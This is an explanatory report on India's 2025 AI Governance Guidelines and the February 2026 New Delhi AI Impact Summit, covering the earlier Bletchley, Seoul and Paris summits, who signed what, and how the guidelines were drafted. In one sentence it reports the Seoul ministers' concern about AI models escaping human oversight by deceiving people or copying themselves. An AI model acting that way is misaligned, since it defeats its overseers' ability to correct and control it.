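# India's AI Governance Guidelines and the New Delhi AI Impact Summit of February 2026

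## The AI summits before New Delhi and India's route to hosting

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) released the India AI Governance Guidelines, a non-binding framework, on 5 November 2025. Three months later, New Delhi hosted the AI Impact Summit, the fourth in a series of international meetings on artificial intelligence that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. MeitY led the work on both, and the Indian government presented the guidelines as a milestone toward the summit and an approach that other developing countries could use.

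MeitY issued the guidelines under the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme that pays for computing power, datasets, models, skills and safety work. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) puts the mission's budget at roughly 1.25 billion US dollars. The guidelines, like the declarations and company promises from the summits, are soft law, meaning principles and commitments that no court or regulator can enforce. Much of what a summit produces is therefore the list of who signed.

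### Bletchley Park, November 2023

About 150 people attended the first meeting, which Britain called the AI Safety Summit. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) states its purpose as "to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI". Frontier AI meant the most capable general-purpose models of the day, plus some narrower systems that could do comparable harm.

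Twenty-eight countries, including China and India, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the strongest models and were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They planned to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and write national policies to match, though these could differ between countries. The declaration mentions developing countries in one sentence, about helping them build AI capacity.

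A smaller group made more concrete promises on the second day. Leaders of ten countries and the EU met ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and agreed to work together on testing new models before and after release. The governments planned to pay for public testing capacity, and the companies agreed to support independent evaluation of their next models. As its own contribution, Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, a government-backed body that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities and researches safety. Several other countries later set up similar institutes.

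India was not in this smaller group, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Its absence can't be explained entirely by the lack of a company building frontier models, since Australia, Italy and Singapore took part without having one on the list. India did join the other attending countries in welcoming a scientific report on frontier AI led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which later became the International AI Safety Report.

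India's delegate was Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior minister for electronics and IT. He took a fairly cautious line, saying that governments had let innovation get ahead of regulation with social media, which had led to toxicity and misinformation, and that India did not want the same for AI (ANI, *India looks at AI with prism of openness, safety, trust and accountability*, 2023). According to IndiaAI (2023), the government's AI portal, he also spoke as chair of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental body for applied AI research and policy, and invited every country to its December meeting in India, though the British summary called the chairmanship "upcoming".

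### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the follow-up, the AI Seoul Summit, whose title no longer included the word "safety". In the UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park*, the hosts promised a leaders' session that would deepen the consensus on safety and also take up innovation and inclusivity.

Leaders and ministers signed different texts in Seoul, and India signed only the ministers'. The leaders' texts were the Seoul Declaration and an annexed statement of intent on safety science, both reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They were backed by ten countries and the EU, the same governments that had joined the testing plan at Bletchley, which India had not joined either. The next day, ministers from 27 countries, including India, and the EU signed a longer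 Ministerial Statement. China attended and joined the discussions but is not listed as a signatory in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

The Ministerial Statement is more specific about risk. It describes severe dangers from models that help non-state actors get chemical or biological weapons, and from models that escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. The signatories planned to define the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and wanted proposals ready before the next summit in France. They also agreed to work with developing countries on research and talent. The leaders backed a network of AI safety institutes that, according to the UK government, would share information about models and track "AI harms and safety incidents".

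Sixteen companies signed separate Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish frameworks for measuring their models' risks and, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, not to develop or deploy systems whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. Going by the list in TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*, nine were American, none was Indian, and the others came from Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

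### Paris, February 2025

France renamed the meeting the AI Action Summit and invited India to share the chair. In *France's AI Action Summit*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, Laura Caroli interpreted "action" as adoption, reflecting President Emmanuel Macron's wish to discuss opportunity rather than risk. The summit was much larger, with more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, and France secured investment pledges of more than €109 billion.

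The main text of the Paris summit was the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. The signatories' priorities were wider access to AI, trustworthy systems, innovation without market concentration, jobs, the environment and international coordination. In a short paragraph on safety, they commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The ministers in Seoul had wanted proposals on risk thresholds by the time of the Paris summit, but the statement contained none.

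Governments made modest promises. Nine founding members, including India, Kenya, Nigeria, Morocco and Chile, launched a platform for public-interest AI, and the signatories backed a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs. The companies' record looks mixed. Ninety-one partners, 37 of them technology companies, joined a coalition on the environmental footprint of AI, according to the French Ministry for Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025). Caroli found that many of the firms that had signed in Seoul had kept their promise to publish safety frameworks, but that none presented one at the official event. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, an essay for the British defence institute RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh described such presentations taking place in hotels around the city.

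Counts of the signatories vary. The Canadian Prime Minister's copy of the Statement lists 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission. CSIS reported 61 countries and blocs, while the Law Gazette reported 60 governments plus the two unions. The list in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has 73 entries, but it repeats Estonia and omits Cambodia, and its later entries include the OECD, UNESCO and the software company Hugging Face. The Canadian figure is the safest because it comes from a signatory government and covers only states and the two unions.

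The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the declaration. Britain gave its reasons on the day, and a minister repeated them in a letter to the House of Lords that July. The government agreed with much of the text, Twycross (2025) wrote, but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" or attention to the harder questions of national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, told the BBC that it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. The prime minister's office denied that it was following Washington, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

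Washington gave no official reasons. The closest it came was Vice President JD Vance's speech to the summit. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025) said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Caroli reported that the Americans disliked the references to multilateralism, inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Ó hÉigeartaigh cited a report in the Times that they also wanted to leave out existential risk and the United Nations. If these accounts are right, the two governments declined to sign for nearly opposite reasons, since London wanted more about security and Washington objected to much of what was already in the text.

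Ó hÉigeartaigh also wrote that several other countries from the Bletchley process refused to sign. The lists of signatories partly support this, since Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye signed at Bletchley but are absent from the Canadian copy of the Paris Statement. Their absence is weaker evidence than a stated refusal would be.

### The Global South and the missing seats

India had been presenting itself as a voice of the Global South, a loosely defined political grouping of developing countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania, well before the Paris summit. Its big opportunity to play that role was its 2023 presidency of the G20, the forum of major economies. The African Union became a permanent member at that year's New Delhi summit, and India used the presidency to promote digital public infrastructure (DPI), shared public digital systems on which other services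 run. India's showpieces are the Aadhaar identity scheme and the UPI payments system.

India's G20 presidency left a thinner record on AI. *India's Vision for AI*, on the government's IndiaAI portal, called India "crucial in building consensus on responsible AI development" during that year. This is the government's own account, and the consensus began earlier, since the G20's AI principles drew on a 2019 OECD recommendation. Still, Indian officials continued to promote the country's role at later summits. At Bletchley, Chandrasekhar told his Australian counterpart that since the G20 summit the world had begun to see the technological potential of India and the Global South. In Paris, Prime Minister Narendra Modi pointed to the DPI that India had built for 1.4 billion people and offered to share the experience, according to *Prime Minister co-chairs AI Action Summit in Paris* (Embassy of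 India, Paris, 2025).

Developing countries had good reason to feel excluded. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Paris summit that "most developing nations find themselves left out in the cold", according to the UN's text of the speech. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, found a "glaring absence" of leadership from these countries in the summits and the agreements around them. They noted that 16 countries had signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject, and that as of July 2025 none were from what they call the Global Majority. Five Latin American states had helped negotiate the treaty.

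Counting the African states on the summits' own lists is a fair test of the complaint, since it avoids arguing over whether Singapore or Saudi Arabia belongs to the Global South.

| Text | Signatories | African states | India | China | US | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries, EU | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley testing plan | 10 countries, EU, 10 companies | 0 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
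| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 10 countries, EU | 0 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries, EU | 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Paris Statement | 58 countries, EU, African Union Commission | 7 | Yes | Yes | No | No |

A few developing countries signed the broad declarations, but they were not in the group that agreed to test models and build institutes together. India likewise signed every broad text and neither of the narrow ones. More African governments signed the Paris Statement than any earlier text, but it had the least to do with testing, and the United States, which has the most frontier AI companies, did not sign it.

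Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted eleven members in the international network of AI safety institutes, with only Kenya and Singapore from the Global South. The official Seoul list also has eleven signatories to the statement of intent behind the network, but Kenya is not one of them. The membership may have changed afterwards, so their figure is best read as approximate. They also argue that the institutes examine frontier models for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control, but have no mandate to check the systems that already score welfare claimants or hospital patients in poorer countries. If they are right, a few more seats in the network would not do much for the Global South.

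### How India got the fourth summit

Okolo and Raji wanted developing countries to help create agreements instead of signing ones that others had drafted. By that standard, the Paris summit was an improvement for India. Abhishek Singh of MeitY and the French diplomat Henri Verdier co-chaired the working group on AI governance that prepared the summit. According to Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, the group met for seven months and brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. Its job was to identify where governments agreed, from technical standards to safety frameworks.

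In the closing address on 11 February 2025, Modi said that GPAI should be "more inclusive of the Global South and its priorities, concerns and needs" and that India "would be happy to host the next Summit", the Lokmat Times reported. Macron's office confirmed the same day that India would host, according to NDTV's *India To Host Next AI Summit* (2025). The Paris Statement does not mention an Indian summit, though it lists other upcoming events in Kigali, Thailand and elsewhere. India's claim to the fourth summit thus rested on its offer as co-chair and on French agreement.

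European officials told CSIS that they were thinking of asking for an end to the summit series, because Paris had produced so little, and of putting the effort into UN processes and GPAI instead. Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that India would host the fourth summit but advised against steering it back towards Bletchley's goals. He argued that safety needed separate channels, and that mixing it with growth and inclusion would weaken all three.

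MeitY's most senior official, S. Krishnan, said in Paris that the emphasis had been on "innovation-driven AI", in contrast to Chandrasekhar's warning at Bletchley. Krishnan also expected India to hold the next summit later in 2025, according to Odisha Bytes' *India To Host Next Global AI Summit Later This Year*, but it was not held until February 2026. By then, "impact" had replaced "action" in the summit's title, and MeitY had published its guidelines.

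## The November 2025 guidelines and how they were presented

Work on the guidelines began in November 2023, a week after the Bletchley Park meeting, when the government set up an advisory group under its Principal Scientific Adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, to develop an AI regulatory framework suited to India. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the data science and AI department at the engineering university IIT Madras, led the subcommittee that wrote the first draft, according to USISPF's *Briefer on MeitY's Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), a note from a US-India business group.

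MeitY opened the draft for comment on 6 January 2025, according to Mondaq's *Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). Storyboard18's *MeitY releases AI governance guidelines report* gives the first deadline as 27 January, but IndiaAI says the consultation closed on 27 February. Companies, think tanks, government bodies and individuals sent more than 2,500 submissions. One of them, the Internet Governance Project's *India's Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025), objected even to the term AI and preferred "advanced machine learning", on the grounds that such applications had been around for 30 years.

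In July 2025, MeitY formed a committee to review the comments and write the final version. Ravindran, who had chaired the subcommittee, chaired this one too, and two other subcommittee members stayed on. Abhishek Singh, India's co-chair of the Paris working group, and the technology lawyer Rahul Matthan joined them. On 5 November, Sood unveiled the result, the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025).

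### What changed after the draft

A newspaper report on the launch, *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025), called the final text a "significantly changed revision" of the draft. *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (2025), by the law firm AZB & Partners, instead described the guidelines as putting the draft's recommendations into operation. Both descriptions are fair, because the committee kept most of the recommendations but changed the reasons for them.

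The draft put minimising harm first, an emphasis the final text reverses. Sridhar (2025), in *India's AI Governance Guidelines Report*, noted that the subcommittee repeatedly made minimising harm the "core focus" of regulation and took its principles from the OECD and Indian industry bodies. According to a summary by the law firm Fox Mandal, the subcommittee even counted enabling innovation as a way of reducing harm, arguing that unclear laws stop people from innovating.

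| | January draft | November guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Eight, by USISPF's count | Seven, from a Reserve Bank of India committee |
| Main emphasis | Minimising harm | Innovation, with safeguards |
| Coordination | Inter-ministerial committee and technical secretariat | AI Governance Group, expert committee and AI Safety Institute |
| Copyright and AI training | Another consultation | Support for considering an exception for text and data mining |
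| Company commitments | Mostly voluntary | Mostly voluntary |
| Separate AI law | Not needed | Not needed "at this stage" |

Matthan (2025) had asked for much of this in January. In *The Report on AI Regulation*, published in Mint, he called the draft's recommendations "largely non-controversial" but wrote that its reasoning leaned too heavily on rich countries. He argued that those countries can do without some of AI's benefits when the risk looks too high, whereas India needs AI to reach people whom public services have missed, and should accept more risk to do it. He also attacked a proposal to use India's data-sharing consent system to give everyone in the AI supply chain a permanent identity, so that officials could trace who was to blame for harm. The final text uses the consent system only as an example of how to handle training data.

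Six months after the column, Matthan was on the drafting committee. It is unclear whether he was responsible for the change, since the published history doesn't show who argued for what, and Ravindran chaired both groups.

### Seven principles and six pillars

The committee adapted its seven principles, or sutras, from the Reserve Bank of India's *FREE-AI Committee Report* (2025), published in August for the financial sector. Both documents use the same names for them: trust; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; understandable by design; and safety, resilience and sustainability. Ravindran, Singh, Matthan and Debjani Ghosh of the government think tank NITI Aayog sat on both committees.

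The principles came from finance, a sector with a strong regulator. The Reserve Bank committee wanted banks to compensate customers fully for losses caused by AI. It also wanted supervisors to be more lenient about a first failure if the bank had tested, audited and reported properly, though repeated failures could still bring penalties. Many other users of AI in India, such as employers screening job applicants, have no supervisor as powerful as a central bank, so the same principles protect people less in those cases.

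The recommendations fall under six pillars: infrastructure, capacity building, policy and regulation, risk mitigation, accountability, and institutions. The first two are mostly about spreading AI through subsidised computing power, shared datasets and training. Under the institutions pillar, a small permanent body called the AI Governance Group (AIGG) would coordinate policy across ministries, advised by a committee of experts. The existing AI Safety Institute would test systems and draft standards, and sector regulators would keep their enforcement powers.

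An action plan sorts the work into three phases but gives no dates:

- **Short term:** set up the AIGG, write a risk framework for India, adopt voluntary commitments and look for gaps in the law.
- **Medium term:** publish common standards, start running a national database of AI incidents, amend laws where necessary and test high-risk uses in regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled trials with some legal immunity.
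- **Long term:** keep the framework under review and adopt new laws as risks and capabilities emerge.

The committee wrote that, given "the current assessment of risks", India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage", because existing laws on information technology, data protection, consumer protection and crime already cover many harms. But it also saw an "urgent need" to review those laws. One of its examples is India's ban on prenatal sex determination, which may need updating because AI that reads medical scans could reveal the sex of a foetus.

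Companies would adopt codes of practice, publish transparency reports and certify themselves, with no legal penalties if they did not. To encourage them, the committee suggested government endorsements, technical help, access to sandboxes and venture capital for responsible firms. It also wanted the incident database to carry no threat of penalties, so that companies would report their own failures.

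The guidelines do propose some mandatory measures, but they aren't fully consistent about them. The committee's recommendations include mandating complaint mechanisms and requiring human oversight in sensitive sectors, yet its practical guidance only advises companies to create a complaint mechanism. The committee did not explain which law would make this mandatory.

### "Innovation over Restraint" and the techno-legal approach

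The third sutra is the most disputed. Its operative sentence reads, "All other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint." Read literally, this means that if two policies offer the same benefits and protection, a regulator should choose the one that leaves more room for innovation. The innovation also has to be responsible, which the committee explained as maximising overall benefit while reducing potential harm.

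The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, argued in The Wire's *Green Light for AI, Orange for Rights* that the principle creates a presumption in favour of deployment whenever regulators are uncertain, and that people who depend on the state for welfare would become test subjects. The literal wording does not go that far, since it applies only when other things are equal. But they rarely are, and the committee did not explain how a regulator should tell when they are.

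The broader reading is more plausible because the committee advises regulators to prioritise "real and present harm" or threats to life, livelihood or well-being, and to avoid licences and mandatory approvals unless these are necessary. A regulator who followed this advice would usually let an untested system go ahead and step in once there was evidence of a problem, which is a much bigger policy choice than a tie-breaker.

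The techno-legal approach concerns how to enforce a rule once it exists. The committee defined it as using technology "to embed legal requirements directly into system design", so that the system applies the rule. Its main example is the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), the consent system that Matthan had defended. DEPA began in finance, where it lets people share their data through consent tokens, which are digital records of permission. The data should not move without a token, whereas in an ordinary system a company could ignore the consent rule and a regulator might find out later.

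Sridhar had complained that the draft did not make clear whether "techno-legal" meant regulation by design or just better tools for regulators. In the final definition, it means regulation by design. The committee also acknowledged the approach's limits. Applying DEPA to AI training could make the use of personal data easier to audit, but privacy technology can reduce a model's performance, and consent at the training stage does little to control how people later use the model. The approach also needs a clear legal objective, so it can't replace a missing law.

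### From a domestic framework to a summit release

The committee's terms of reference were domestic, covering innovation and risk in India, a rationale based on local factors, and guidance for Indian firms and regulators. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* discuss diplomacy only briefly, recommending that India take part in international forums and "deliver tangible outcomes" as host of the February summit. They add that India's balanced approach "could benefit countries in the Global South", and their action plan lists international credibility among the hoped-for results. MeitY's S. Krishnan made a bolder claim in his foreword, but he was describing India's digital public infrastructure as a "globally replicable model", not the guidelines.

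Officials were more ambitious at the launch. The government's press release, *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (Press Information Bureau, 2025), called the launch "a key milestone ahead of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026". Sood said the IndiaAI Mission would "inspire many nations, especially across the Global South". *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* reported that Singh went further, saying the guidelines "can be a role model for AI governance globally". It described the launch as one in a steady flow of "pre-events" for the summit.

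Much of the launch was still aimed at an Indian audience. Ravindran said the committee had avoided the word "regulation" so that people would not see the document as "something that throttles AI adoption in India". Krishnan said the government had no immediate plans for an AI law but would act quickly if an urgent need arose. The winners of a hackathon on using AI to find minerals were announced at the same event.

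The third version came on 15 February 2026, just before the summit. The Press Information Bureau's official explainer, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), describes the guidelines as "releasing in AI Impact Summit 2026", although they had been public for more than three months. It presents the same sutras, pillars and action plan, and credits the same July 2025 committee. It updates some background facts, such as the number of datasets on the government's AI platform, which had grown from 1,500 to more than 9,500, but still lists the AIGG as one of the committee's recommendations.

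The government therefore linked an existing document to the summit, and a reader who saw only the explainer would probably have thought the document was new. This is good evidence of how the government presented the guidelines, but not of why it wrote them, since drafting began in 2023 and the first draft was out a month before Modi offered to host the summit. "Releasing" may also have been careless wording, or may have referred to a planned presentation at the event.

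The summit may have influenced when the government published the final text. Sinha (2025), in *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing*, called the timing "significant" because India could now present a governance framework to visiting leaders. He thought the guidelines achieved little beyond letting the government "tick off" the need for one. The press release shows that officials had the summit in mind on launch day, but not that they chose the date because of it.

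### Could another country use the model?

The committee's case for the Global South rests on digital public infrastructure (DPI). Countries with little AI infrastructure may find it too expensive to offer AI services to their whole population. If they have shared digital systems for identity, authentication, data exchange and payments, developers can build on those instead of creating their own for every service. The services should then be cheaper, easier to expand and better suited to local needs. The committee added that DPI can have privacy and transparency built in.

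The Reserve Bank report gives the example of a voice assistant that lets people make payments in their own language. In India, its developers could use Aadhaar to identify the customer and UPI to move the money. They would still need speech data in that language, a working model and computers to run it. DPI lowers the cost of everything around the model, which may be a large part of the total, but the committee gave no figures. India is also subsidising access to more than 38,000 AI chips, which suggests that DPI alone isn't enough.

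The argument also holds only if a country already has DPI that works well for poor people. The Internet Freedom Foundation pointed out in The Wire that failed biometric matches can already exclude Indians from food rations. Adding AI to such a system could spread the benefits, as the committee hoped, or make the exclusions harder to challenge.

To test the legal half of the model, suppose a fraudster clones a man's face and voice, posts a video in which the man seems to beg for emergency money, and collects payments from his relatives. The laws the committee cited would apply roughly as follows.

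Section 66D of the Information Technology Act covers fraudsters who cheat by impersonation with a computer. The Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, India's criminal code of 2023, adds offences of impersonation, forgery and defamation. These offences apply whether or not the fraudster used AI.

Section 79 of the Information Technology Act protects platforms from liability for what their users post, subject to conditions. Together with rules from 2021, it requires them to exercise due diligence and remove unlawful content, including harmful deepfakes.

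The law is unclear on whether the maker of the cloning tool is liable. The committee thought the protection in Section 79 would probably not cover many systems that generate content. It recommended amending the Act and left the liability of developers for further discussion.

The committee cited the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, which requires consent for the use of personal data, as the law that applies to AI models trained on such data without consent. Parliament had passed the Act in 2023, but when the committee wrote, the government had not yet issued the rules that would bring it into force.

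The committee recommended training police and prosecutors to investigate AI crimes. It acknowledged that malicious users can get around watermarks and other tools for tracing content. It proposed an expert committee on standards for authenticating content and asked the future AI Governance Group (AIGG) to review the law on deepfakes.

The government was already going beyond voluntary measures on this problem. A separate proposal would have required AI-generated content to carry a label covering at least 10% of the visual display, or an audible label for 10% of an audio clip's length (Murali Krishnan, *India charts its own course on AI regulation*, for the German broadcaster DW, 2025). By February, the official explainer listed 2026 rules on AI-generated and deepfake content among India's existing policies.

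All the binding duties in this example come from Indian statutes and rules, not the guidelines. A country without those laws might still prosecute the fraudster under ordinary fraud law, but it would have a harder time making the platform remove the video. DPI hardly matters here, except perhaps in helping police trace the payments.

Such a country could copy the sutras, the voluntary commitments, the incident database and the coordinating group at fairly low cost. It could also copy the committee's method of listing likely harms and checking which laws apply to each, but not the conclusion that existing laws are mostly enough, which depends on a country's laws and how well it enforces them. The techno-legal measures would be harder still to copy because they need both a clear rule and a technical system that can apply it.

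### The argument over voluntary measures

Amlan Mohanty, one of the lead authors, defended India's approach in comments to DW. He said it "favors self-regulation and voluntary measures" and gives developers more freedom than the EU's AI Act, which imposes strict obligations based on risk categories. Paul Emmanuel, who runs a data analytics company, compared the present to the internet's dial-up era and thought it was too early for roadblocks. Business Standard's editorial *Governing AI* (2025) called the guidelines a pragmatic way to manage risk "without stifling innovation".

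Yash Shah, co-founder of a software company, likened the EU's rules to airport security and India's to the quicker checks in a metro station. He said a financial start-up in Bengaluru could launch an AI system for assessing borrowers sooner than it could in Europe. That may be true, but lending is an awkward example of voluntary governance, because the committee's own list of existing rules includes the Reserve Bank's 2022 digital lending guidelines, which require transparency, consent and accountability in automated decisions.

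Some of the criticism also overstates what the guidelines leave out. Urvashi Aneja of the research firm Digital Futures Lab told Murali Krishnan that they were silent on psychological and environmental harms and did not discuss market concentration. But the committee described how recommendation algorithms can harm children's mental development, asked for resource-efficient models and listed market concentration as a source of systemic risk. These mentions are brief, so her broader complaint that the guidelines cover risk unevenly still has some merit. The lawyer Pawan Duggal objected that companies face no consequences for ignoring the guidelines, and wanted a dedicated AI law.

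Shefali Malhotra, also of Digital Futures Lab, offered the most useful critique because she set out when voluntary measures might work. *What It Will Take for India's New AI Governance Guidelines to Work* (Malhotra, 2025) listed five conditions: a competitive market, innovation aimed at social goals, thorough risk assessment, disclosure backed by independent audits, and redress for people who are harmed. Malhotra doubted that India's market was competitive enough, citing a study by the country's competition regulator that found a few large firms dominating several levels of the AI industry.

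Malhotra also cited the record of voluntary commitments elsewhere. According to a 2024 assessment by MIT Technology Review, AI companies that made pledges to the White House did more adversarial testing and watermarking, but fell short on consumer protection, personal data and environmental impact. These results cover only one set of pledges in another country, but they suggest that companies are more willing to adopt technical safeguards than to accept limits on their business.

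The committee allowed for voluntary measures to become mandatory "as the industry matures", but set no test for when. MeitY "may publish a schedule" for compliance within the next 9 to 12 months, and binding enforcement "may be necessary" later. This commitment is weaker than the Internet Freedom Foundation thought. It understood that MeitY would consider binding rules if the voluntary ones proved inadequate over that period.

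## The February 2026 summit and the New Delhi Declaration

The AI Impact Summit opened on 16 February 2026 at Bharat Mandapam, a convention centre in New Delhi, and was due to end on 20 February. Its declaration came out late on the 21st, which is probably why Digital India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) dates the summit 16–21 February. According to that official account, about 600,000 people attended in person, and there were delegations from more than 100 countries and 20 international organisations.

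The Paris summit had just over 1,000 participants, but the two figures aren't really comparable, since New Delhi's presumably includes everyone who visited the exhibition halls. The number of senior politicians is a better measure. Foreign ministry spokesman Randhir Jaiswal counted 20 world leaders and 45 ministerial-level delegations, according to New Kerala's *India AI Summit 2026 Hailed as Grand Success, Showcases Global Leadership* (2026). *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a set of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, puts the number of heads of state or government at 22. Neither the United States nor China sent its head of state, according to NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*.

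### Three sutras and seven chakras

The organisers gave the summit three themes, or sutras: People, Planet and Progress. The guidelines have their own seven sutras. Seven working groups, called chakras, sat under the summit's themes. The Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) lists them as human capital, inclusion, safe and trusted AI, science, resilience and efficiency, democratising AI resources, and economic development and social good. More than 100 countries took part in the working groups.

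The groups produced charters, platforms, playbooks and sets of principles, and the declaration has one short passage for each group in which the endorsers acknowledge its work. Negotiators had finished the wording before anyone arrived. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), an internal paper for member states dated 10 February, contains a revised draft with a blank for the number of countries. The draft matches the final text apart from copy-editing. The speeches therefore had no effect on the wording, and only the list of endorsers remained to be settled that week.

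The Press Information Bureau still called the third group "Safe and Trusted AI" on 8 February, but the matching heading in the draft two days later was "Secure and Trusted AI". Tejas Bharadwaj, in the Carnegie India collection, wrote that the group had proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared store of material for testing AI systems. The declaration has a "Trusted AI Commons" with much the same purpose, so it looks like the same project renamed. It is unclear who asked for the change.

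### Modi's M.A.N.A.V. framework

Prime Minister Narendra Modi presented his own framework in his inaugural address on 19 February. He called it M.A.N.A.V., after the Hindi word for "human". Press Information Bureau's *PM Narendra Modi’s Human-Centric AI Odyssey* (2026) sets out the five parts:

- Moral and Ethical Systems: fairness, transparency and human oversight in how people design and use AI.
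- Accountable Governance: transparent rules and robust oversight.
- National Sovereignty: national control that extends to data, algorithms and digital infrastructure.
- Accessible and Inclusive AI: a technology that benefits society broadly and is not the monopoly of a few.
- Valid and Legitimate Systems: AI that is lawful and that people can verify, with deepfakes as the main worry.

The bureau listed existing Indian programmes under each part, and put the guidelines under Accountable Governance, next to the IndiaAI Mission. It wrote that the two together create a "transparent regulatory architecture" that ensures AI systems remain explainable and lawful. This claim is too strong, because the guidelines carry no penalties. Among the measures the bureau listed, the clearest example of binding law is the 2026 rules on AI-generated content, which the government made separately. The bureau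 also cited a Guinness World Record for 250,946 pledges to use AI responsibly, collected in 24 hours, as evidence of national commitment.

M.A.N.A.V. does not appear in the declaration, whose text dated from nine days before Modi spoke, but the two share a Sanskrit motto about welfare and happiness for all. The bureau had also used that motto before the summit.

### What the declaration contains

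The full text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) is a couple of pages long. Its seven pillars follow the seven working groups.

| Pillar | What the endorsers recognised | Attached initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI Resources | Countries need connectivity and affordable access to AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
| Economic Growth and Social Good | Wide adoption and open-source applications can help successful uses spread | Global AI Impact Commons |
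| Secure and Trusted AI | Security, voluntary industry measures, technical solutions and suitable policy all matter | Trusted AI Commons and a guidance note |
| Science | Lack of research infrastructure holds back scientific use of AI | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
| Access for Social Empowerment | AI can give more people access to knowledge and services | A platform for exchanging knowledge and practices |
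| Human Capital | Workers, officials and the public need training | Reskilling principles and a workforce playbook |
| Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency | AI puts growing demands on energy and natural resources | Principles on efficient AI and an infrastructure playbook |

The declaration and everything attached to it are voluntary. For most of the initiatives, the endorsers only "take note", which in diplomatic usage acknowledges something without committing anyone to it. They went slightly further on energy, recognising that the principles on efficient AI "would guide us". They did not agree to do anything specific by a set date, or to pay for anything.

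The declaration takes note of the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary framework for widening access to resources such as computing power and datasets. According to Nidhi Singh of Carnegie India, 25 countries and international organisations endorsed the charter itself. That is little more than a quarter of the number that endorsed the declaration.

The Global AI Impact Commons, the most developed of the initiatives, is an online collection of AI projects that have produced measurable results. Each entry follows a standard format and lists the project's outcomes, its partners, and the money, staff and technology it needed. Singh and her colleague Shruti Mittal gave the example of Adalat AI, a system that Indian courts use. According to its entry, it succeeded partly because it needs modest resources and India has a common-law legal system. An official in an African country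 with similar courts can therefore judge whether it would work there, and pilots have begun.

They also warned that the Commons' entries will go out of date without a permanent institution and steady funding, and said it would be more useful if it also covered failed projects. Carnegie India helped build the Commons, so these reservations are more credible than its praise.

Under the energy pillar, India has signed voluntary principles in favour of AI that uses less energy and water. Adarsh Ranjan, writing in the same collection, pointed out that a company can build a data centre in India without a comprehensive environmental impact assessment, and that MeitY's 2023 efficiency guidelines for data centres are only advisory. If a new data centre drained the local groundwater, residents could not sue under the principles. India would have to change its own rules to give them grounds to do so.

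### Who endorsed it, and why the counts differ

During the summit week, IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw expected at least 70 endorsers, according to Time, and by Friday he hoped for more than 80. He told reporters there was already "huge consensus" and that "we are just trying to maximize the number", the American news site Common Dreams reported.

The number then went on rising because countries could still join after the summit, and reporters often mixed up countries with organisations:

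- On 21 February, Vaishnaw announced 86 countries and two international organisations, 88 in all, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026).
- By 24 February, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).
- The foreign ministry's final list has 92 entries: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency that finances farming in poor areas.

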